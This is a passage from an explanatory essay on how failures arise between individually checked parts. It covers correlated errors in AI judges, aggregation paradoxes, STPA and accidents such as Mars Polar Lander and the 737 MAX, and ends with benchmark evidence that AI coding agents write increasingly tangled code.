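Further unanimous evidence can lower confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine testing a Roman pot for a trace element to tell whether it came from Britain or Italy. The test is positive 70% of the time for British pots and 30% for Italian ones, but 1% of pots are contaminated and test positive 90% of the time, wherever they came from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls back towards 50%, because a long run of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot than of an uncontaminated British one. There is no such fall in the example of the ten studies, but only because the invalid method is no more likely to give a favourable result than a valid one applied to a safe system. If an invalid method always gave favourable results,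 the likelihood ratio would peak at 6.4 after four studies and drop to 4.1 after ten.

Very small risk estimates are especially sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, but nothing removes it completely.

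### How far AI reviewers share errors

The 10% in the example is invented, but researchers can measure how often AI reviewers go wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Five open models, each with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. The average correlation between their errors was ρ = 0.206, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that the judges always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

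n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

The formula describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, not the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong. Shared errors reduce the extra confidence that anyone should draw from the judges' agreement, but the judges can still be accurate. The majority vote of those three models was right in 93% of cases, slightly more often than that of a larger, more varied panel.

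*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Using a different model for review probably helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, and reviews by different models in 37–46%. But these figures cover only reported defects, so they leave out the dangerous ones, which every reviewer missed.

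### The preface paradox

An author may have good grounds for believing each sentence in a long book. But the author's earlier long books all turned out to contain mistakes, so the author also has good grounds for writing in the preface that this one surely does too. These beliefs can't all be true, because the book can't contain a mistake if every sentence in it is right.

Makinson published this puzzle in 1965, after noticing such an apology in Raymond Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics. The textbook's 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs one knows are jointly inconsistent.

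The paradox shows that a team can be right to approve every part of a work and also right to expect a fault in the finished product. The approvals may have been careful and the product good, since one error in a thousand sentences is enough to make the preface true. The team also can't tell from this where the fault is, because good evidence against a long conjunction needn't be good evidence against any one of its claims (Williams 2018, *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*). The author therefore has no particular sentence to withdraw, and withdrawing enough of them to be safe would leave little of the book.

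Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. Henry Kyburg had already rejected the rule that anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that every ticket will. Critics reply that if inconsistency is tolerable, it's hard to see why a paradox should ever make anyone revise a belief. A possible answer is that an inconsistency spread over a thousand claims may be tolerable when one among four is not. Other philosophers keep the rule Kyburg rejected and say that the author should think each sentence very probable without fully believing it. Kyburg objected that such a strict standard would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

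The most useful reply in practice is to keep track of degrees of confidence. Hawthorne and Bovens develop such an account in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*. A person can, without contradiction, be 0.999 confident in each of a thousand sentences and only 0.37 confident that all of them are true. This is easy to miss when a checker records each sentence as "passed" instead of 0.999, because a thousand passes seem to add up to a pass for the whole.

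Williams objects instead that nobody can believe the conjunction of all the claims in a long book, because it is too complex to think. The same is true of a large codebase. But the belief the author states in the preface doesn't require thinking that conjunction. It rests on how earlier books turned out, and a team can keep the same kind of record for its finished products.

### Reviewers who disagree

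Turning uncertain judgements into yes-or-no verdicts causes another problem when several people vote. For example, three reviewers might assess a two-part work and all agree that it is sound if and only if both parts are.

| | Part A sound? | Part B sound? | Whole sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

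Even when each reviewer is consistent, the majority can approve both parts of a piece of work and reject the whole. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, generalized it as the discursive dilemma. If the work has three parts and each of three reviewers finds fault with a different one, every part passes by two votes to one, even though all three reject the whole.

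List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that allows each person any consistent set of opinions, gives everyone equal weight, and treats every claim by the same rule can guarantee group verdicts that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. The table nearly proves this. "A is sound", "B is sound" and "the whole is not sound" each have two supporters out of three, so the procedure must accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept that the whole is sound. That implies that A is sound, which the procedure has rejected.

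So a group has to give something up. It can let the votes on the parts decide the verdict on the whole, let one person decide, or require a larger majority and leave some questions open. Guaranteeing consistency across a thousand parts and the whole would require a majority of more than 99.9%, which in most groups means unanimity. Discussion may bring the reviewers closer to agreement, but it isn't guaranteed to.

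The dilemma shows that the tally for each part leaves out whether the same people approved all the parts, which is relevant to the whole. It doesn't show which verdict is correct, and it disappears if the reviewers agree or a proof settles each part.

A team can estimate the consequences of choosing either procedure. Suppose three reviewers each judge each of two parts correctly with probability 0.8, independently. If both parts are sound, voting on the parts approves the work 80% of the time, and voting on the whole approves it 70% of the time. If one part is faulty, voting on the parts wrongly approves the work 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the whole. Voting on the whole is more cautious here, and it makes sense where releasing a faulty work would do much more harm than delaying a sound one.

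## Failures that arise between parts

In the calculations above, each join was counted as one more part with its own probability of error. In practice a join is often harder to check than a part, because nobody has written down what each part requires of the other. Engineers in aviation, spaceflight and cloud computing have investigated failures at joins for decades. Their reports are the best evidence for premise 3. They are also relevant to premise 4, because they record which checks could have caught each failure.

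### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often treat as the same property. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it avoids losses, meaning deaths, damage or anything else its stakeholders find unacceptable. For example, a car that won't start is unreliable, but it does no harm while parked in a garage.

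Reliable parts can also cause a loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so every device worked, but nobody could drive the rental cars off when the ferries reached port. The ferry service stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, draws failures and accidents as overlapping circles. Some failures are harmless and some accidents involve no failure, but traditional methods mostly look for accidents that do.

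Those methods estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works if the parts operate independently, behave in the system as they do alone, are free of feedback loops, and interact in ways an analyst can examine one pair at a time. These conditions hold for an object's weight, and they held closely enough for the safety of older electromechanical equipment. Software often breaks them because it lets designers connect far more parts than anyone can keep track of.

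Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a pilot or a manager, sends commands to some process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, a representation of the process's state. If the process model is wrong, a controller that follows its rules perfectly can still give a dangerous command. STAMP also covers ordinary breakdowns, since a broken sensor can make a process model wrong.

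### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for anticipating such accidents. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate it on an aircraft's wheel brakes, which a control unit can apply automatically after landing.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths and damage to the aircraft. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole aircraft that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This could happen if it slows too little after landing, or if it slows during takeoff after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a requirement, such as that the aircraft must not brake after V1. They leave "brake failure" off the list because naming a broken part this early would draw attention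 away from accidents in which nothing breaks.

Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. The crew can arm the automatic brake or press the pedals, and the control unit commands the brakes. The unit receives wheel speeds and signals from switches that close when the wheels carry the aircraft's weight. The crew receive reports of faults in the unit. The diagram alone can reveal mistakes, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part without either detecting the conflict.

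In the third step, the analysts go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four ways, which Leveson and Thomas say cover every possibility:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the automatic brake |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The crew armed the brake, but it does not engage after landing |
| It comes when it should not | The brake engages during a normal takeoff |
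| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The brake engages too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. In the first row, a soft touchdown in a crosswind might leave too little weight on the wheels to close the switches. The control unit's process model then still has the aircraft in the air, so the unit doesn't brake, even though nothing has broken.

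Something similar happened with the thrust reversers of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft by redirecting its engines' thrust forwards. The switches did not register the landing, so the reversers stayed closed. The pilots expected them to open and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

An engineer might respond by having the brake unit also treat fast-spinning wheels as a sign of landing. But wheels also spin fast during takeoff, so fixing the first row this way could cause the accident in the second. STPA makes such conflicts easier to see because it puts both rows in the same table.

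The fourth step depends most on the analysts' skill. The four-way classification may be complete, but nothing similar guarantees that the analysts have thought of every way an unsafe command could arise. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers can get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Mars Polar Lander

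NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, that the engines had probably shut down 40 metres above the ground. The board could not be certain, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

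Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software had to respond to the sensors almost at once. But the sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. In most tests this signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. JPL says engineers understood this behaviour.

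The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if the same sensor signalled contact twice in a row. It began reading them long before landing because the system's requirements, based on a lesson from earlier missions, called for a constant load on the processor. It could shut down the engines only after the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres. At that point it tested the sensors and ignored any that was signalling contact, treating it as broken.

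The false signals had stopped about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed the test. But the software had stored the false touchdown and never cleared it, so it cut the engines once it was allowed to. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says of this accident that "All components performed exactly as designed!" But according to JPL, the system's requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. They didn't mention false signals, which were the reason for the rule, and whoever wrote the software's specification left the rule out. The software therefore met its specification but not the system requirement it came from, which JPL calls a software error. The case still supports Leveson's distinction, because a test of the software against its specification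 would have found nothing wrong.

Several people came close to finding the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. Warwick, in a news report on the investigation, adds that other tests missed the signals because the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and that nobody repeated those tests with the correct wiring. Shortly before the landing, a JPL team listed premature engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

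Afterwards, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister spacecraft in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to have shut down the engines. The successor mission corrected the software with one line of code that clears the stored value. The case is good evidence for premise 3, because the fault didn't show in either part. But it is weak evidence for premise 4, since a correctly wired test of both parts together would very probably have exposed the fault.

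### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing therefore added MCAS, a software function that automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down.

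On each flight, one part did fail. One of the two angle-of-attack sensors read higher than the other, by about 20 degrees on the first flight and 59 on the second, and MCAS acted on the false reading. But aircraft designers expect sensors to fail, and a failed sensor should not be enough to bring down an airliner. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its command as the second.

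Boeing had considered a false sensor reading and an unwanted MCAS command separately. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how Boeing studied the unwanted command in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and see the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately, and rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

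The simulation left out the false angle reading that caused the command. On the MAX, such a reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to deal with these warnings while the stabilizer kept moving. On the Indonesian flight, automatic nose-down commands occurred more than 20 times in about six minutes.

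Boeing's assumption had some basis. On the preceding flight of the same aircraft, another crew had the same sensor fault, switched off the electric trim after several automatic movements, and landed. But the NTSB pointed out that three crews each responded differently, and none gave the immediate response on which the rating depended.

Boeing's assumptions about the false sensor reading came from earlier aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found that adding MCAS had made those assumptions invalid in some conditions, because a false reading could now move the stabilizer as well as set off warnings. So one analysis covered the warnings and another covered the stabilizer movement, but neither covered the two together, which is what the pilots faced.

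JATR found that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received. The description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and Boeing had reused parts of the old safety assessment without enough further evaluation. The rules encouraged this by requiring a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft to assess the areas it changes and the areas they affect, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft.

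Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it from certain high-speed turns to low speeds. Boeing then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same rating, but some certification papers, including a preliminary safety assessment, never described the extension. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function.

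JATR believes that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. JATR made this judgement in hindsight, but analysts already had suitable methods. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard that contained guidance on assessing a function as a whole, and JATR says Boeing should have used that guidance here.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and dozens of other Microsoft services began to fail, disrupting millions of accounts for around 24 hours. This case did involve a faulty part, a defective software update that Microsoft had installed in July on the gateway servers that carry its Microsoft 365 traffic. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update then ran worldwide for more than three months without any effect.

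Under certain loads, the defect made many processes wait for the same locked resource, and work piled up until the server stopped responding. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because it is worse on machines with more processor cores, and the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. A better test of that one part might have found the defect, so the outage is weaker evidence for premise 3 than Mars Polar Lander is.

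But the defect caused an outage only in combination with other problems. About 15 hours earlier, a problem with Teams had moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also carried email. An unrelated problem from the previous day had taken nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16% more work. Microsoft says the lost capacity had no impact on its own. When US traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to stall.

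The traffic management system redirected users to healthy servers, as intended, but the extra load made those servers stall too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, so if total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have received more than five times its usual share. Gaps between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure but did not, because of another problem. Restarting servers didn't help much, since the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back.

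### Overloads that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a general pattern in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state and feedback keeps it there after the shock has passed. An example much like one in the paper needs only a database and a rule for retries.

Suppose a database can answer 300 queries a second and the web servers send it 280. If a query gets no answer within a second, the web server sends it once more. Then the network fails for ten seconds. Every query goes unanswered, so the web servers send each one twice, and when the network recovers the database faces 560 queries a second. It falls behind and answers too late, so the web servers keep sending every query twice and the overload continues indefinitely.

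Operators have to cut original requests below 150 a second to end the overload, because 150 requests plus 150 retries reach the database's limit of 300. The system had looked healthy at 280 requests a second, and would have continued to until something disturbed it. Below 150, it would have recovered from the same network fault by itself.

The retry rule is the same one that caused the double charge in the online shop, and it's just as sensible on its own. Bronson and colleagues argue that engineers should treat the feedback as the real cause of such a failure, since many different shocks could start it. If engineers prevent only the previous shock, the weakness remains.

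The Microsoft outage is only partly similar. Redirected and waiting traffic kept knocking out servers, but the July defect was also present throughout, and engineers wrote a new update to remove it. Without the defect, the feedback might not have sustained the outage.

### How common these failures are

The best-known figures come from *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), which classified 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo probes. About half, 197, could have had serious consequences, and only three of those were coding mistakes inside a module. Interface faults accounted for roughly a third of the errors on Voyager and a fifth on Galileo. Most of the others were functional faults, in which the software didn't do what the spacecraft needed, often because someone had misunderstood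 or omitted a requirement.

Tests of the separate modules had presumably removed most of the coding mistakes before Lutz's count began. The figures therefore describe the errors that remained after engineers had checked the parts, rather than software errors overall, which makes them more relevant to premise 3.

In cloud computing, the share is smaller. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., 2023) examined 55 incidents at major cloud providers and attributed 11 (20%) to mismatches between interacting systems. It did not count cases in which one system went down and caused others to fail. It also examined 120 mismatches between widely used open-source systems. About half concerned data, for example when one system wrote a value in a form that another interpreted differently. Failures sustained by feedback are a separate but overlapping group. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al.,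 2022) found that such failures caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade.

These numbers are all shares of known failures, so they don't measure how likely a system of well-checked parts is to fail. They also depend on how investigators classify mixed cases such as the Microsoft outage, which could reasonably count as either a faulty part or an interaction failure. Still, a fifth of serious incidents is too many to dismiss as bad luck, and checks on the parts remain useful for the rest.

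### Whether such accidents are avoidable

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever precautions people take. These systems have two properties. They are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

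On this view, extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds new interactions. Mars Polar Lander gives some support to this view. Its software recorded the false touchdown because it started reading the sensors early to avoid a known problem.

The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied organizations that run dangerous operations with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They found constant training, people who check one another's work, open reporting of mistakes, and a readiness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. La Porte and Consolini (1991) called their account *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. But Scott Sagan, who had expected to side with these researchers, examined the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits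 of Safety* (1993) and found enough narrow escapes that he favoured Perrow's view.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson and colleagues (2009) think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can often redesign a system to remove a dangerous interaction or give people more time to respond. They think high reliability researchers are too optimistic, because an organization can follow its procedures reliably and still be unsafe if the procedures are wrong.

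Aviation's record counts against the strongest version of Perrow's claim. JATR reported in 2019 that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The US run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but aviation is still a complex system that people have made very safe.

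Aviation's safety record refutes Perrow, at least for flying, if "unavoidable" means that the risk must stay high. If he means only that the risk never reaches zero, no safety record could refute him, but his claim then helps little in deciding how far to trust any particular system. The record is less clear evidence that analysis can find interaction failures in advance, because airlines and manufacturers also learned from many crashes. A new kind of system has no such history, and it is hard to establish a low accident rate by testing because rare failures seldom appear in any practical number of trials.

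Leveson and Thomas offer more direct evidence, saying that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that traditional methods found, and many more. The additional scenarios often involved software or no failure. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight.

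STPA still requires trained people. Thomas puts the training at about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, after which participants must demonstrate the method on a real system. The analysts also need access to everyone who knows something relevant, which the reviewers of the lander's touchdown code did not have. A change to one part can invalidate an analysis of the whole. Nobody repeated the full analysis when MCAS was extended to low speeds, and doing so might have shown that the earlier analysis no longer held.

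The reviewers have to be numerous and experienced enough to question what they receive. At the time of JATR's review, Boeing's in-house certification organization had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. JATR recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, with effort in proportion to that effect. This requires someone who understands the whole aircraft well enough to know which changes are minor.

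## Architectural choices in code written by AI

Unlike an interaction failure, a poor architectural choice may never show up when the system runs. The program can give correct answers for years, and the problem appears only when somebody wants to make a small change and finds that it requires rewriting most of the code.

### Two designs for one program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that results from moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The line "checks miss faults" gives three entries:

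- checks miss faults
- faults checks miss
- miss faults checks

The first design has one module for each main step: reading the lines, making the versions, sorting them and printing the list. The modules read the stored text directly, so they all depend on its format, which packs four characters into each unit of memory. In the second design, a single module stores the text, and the others call it to get parts of the text, such as the third character of the second word of line 5.

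Both designs work, but if the programmers later decide to store the text differently, they have to change every module of the first design and only one module of the second. Parnas's rule is to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to make each module hide one of them from the rest. He expected most programmers to choose the first design because it follows the order of the program's steps.

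The two designs could produce identical machine code, and then no test of the running program could tell them apart, not even an end-to-end test. This example supports premise 3 more clearly than Mars Polar Lander does, because a correctly wired test of both parts would probably have revealed the lander's fault.

People can still check an architecture. Parnas compared two designs by listing five likely changes and working out which modules each would affect. One of the five, a change in the input format, affects a single module in both designs, so the first design is worse only if certain other changes come. The check is quick once the list exists, but the list is a forecast. Even Parnas found a mistake in the second design afterwards. The design fixed the order of the shifted lines, which needlessly ruled out some later improvements.

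AI agents make the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct today, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

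The benchmark caught this because its grading rules required the new function for the whole message. So people can turn a judgement about future changes into a check, but it takes a lot of work. Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, wrote the tasks and rules and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, said a system has conceptual integrity when its parts follow one set of ideas. Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, quotes his view that this is "the most important consideration in system design" and calls it perhaps the book's most enduring lesson. A system can lack conceptual integrity even if every module is good, for instance if each module reports errors in its own way. In a passage reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Conceptual Integrity*, Brooks writes that a few good minds give a system unity, but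 a large system needs many workers to be finished on time. His answer was to let a small number of architects decide what the system should be and have others build it. A developer with a hundred coding agents has plenty of builders but still needs someone to decide what they should build.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks set one task in a codebase that people have already designed, so an agent never has to build on its own design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026, revised May 2026) sets 36 problems that require it to do so. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints in total. At each one, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses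 the internal structure. The tests at each checkpoint include those from all earlier checkpoints, and the agent never sees them.

One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint the tool has to find exact phrases and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that follow the structure of code, so that print($X) finds every call to "print" and reports what is inside the brackets. The fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

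A tool that treats files as plain text can pass the first two checkpoints. At the third, it might have to extract the argument from print(len(name)). A text pattern that stops at the first closing bracket will report "len(name", without its closing bracket. A pattern that continues to the last closing bracket will fail when the line contains a second call. The tool needs a parser for each language, which turns code into a tree of nested expressions. Two agents could pass every test at the first checkpoint with different designs. If one gave each language its own replaceable component at the start, it can put the parsers there. If the other spread Python-specific logic through the program, it has to rework that logic for the second checkpoint and again for the fifth.

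Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of decline, so they defined structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of points where a function branches. Each function f then has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

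Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and eight functions with a CC of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 2 × 5 = 10 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160/240, or about 0.67.

The researchers tested 15 models, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints on a strict measure that requires the program to pass every test so far. That figure reflects thoroughness as much as architecture, because a program that misses one detail at the second checkpoint can fail all the later ones. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of features stated or shown in the specification counted.

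Erosion rose in 77% of runs. In a problem called forge, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent began with a standard component for reading command-line options, but by the end it had replaced this with hand-written code that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, when one shared function would have been enough.

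Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects written mostly by people, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The projects' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, and the typical rise between sampled versions was about a fifth of the agents' rise per checkpoint. The two rises aren't directly comparable, because every checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while a sampled version may contain only a small edit. The human projects had also all been maintained, which probably makes erosion in human code look lower than it is.

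The agents' instructions also mattered a good deal. The standard prompt told them to implement the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." A second prompt, which warned against bad habits such as overgrown functions and heavy nesting, lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but also lowered its strict pass rate from 14.8% to 9.2%. A third prompt, which told agents to plan first, also lowered erosion and usually the strict pass rate. With these two prompts, the code generally started out better but declined no more slowly, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem under the second prompt.

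### What erosion scores leave out

Programs with high erosion do barely worse at the next checkpoint, though they should do worse if erosion makes code harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues report a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate, and 0.167 between erosion and that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The researchers tried nine versions of the erosion formula, and none predicted the pass rate as well as program length did.

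The harm may take longer than eight checkpoints to appear. But the formula also leaves out much of what architects care about. The large function in the worked example has 15 branch points. An agent could cut it at an arbitrary line into two functions with 7 and 8 branch points, giving them CCs of 8 and 9. Erosion would drop from 0.67 to 0, but the program would be no easier to change. Parnas's two indexing programs could also have the same erosion score, because the formula doesn't measure how many functions depend on the storage format.

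A more direct test would give the same agent two programs that pass the same tests, ask for the same change to both, and compare how much work each takes. LibraryDesignBench seems closer to this. *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, which runs several benchmarks and helped fund this one, describes LibraryDesignBench as measuring how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. The best model there, Opus 5.5, passes 48.9% of the time.

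SlopCodeBench gives good evidence that agents write increasingly tangled code when told only to meet the specification, but much weaker evidence that the tangling causes them to fail. The case for premise 3 rests more on Parnas's argument, which does not depend on measurements.

### What maintainers would accept

Reviewers look for weaknesses that tests miss, so their decisions are another measure of the code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of a benchmark of real software issues. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of these changes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

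Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI approval rates by that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

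The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive comments and revise the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable changes, and thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems. The study also provides less evidence about architecture than its headline implies. Some rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, and changes that small usually involve few architectural choices.

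The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The benchmark is also dated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have appeared in training data.

Newer models show a similar gap on Senior SWE-bench, which scores whether code works and whether it follows good design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks on behaviour alone but only 15.9% once design counted too. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5% on behaviour alone and 29.1% with design included. Someone who chose between the two models by their test results would have picked GPT-5.5, whose designs were worse.

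These scores depend heavily on the grading. Snorkel AI (2026) revised the benchmark three weeks later, and GPT-5.5 then scored 29.5% with design included, almost twice its earlier score. Three models tied for first at 34.7%.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

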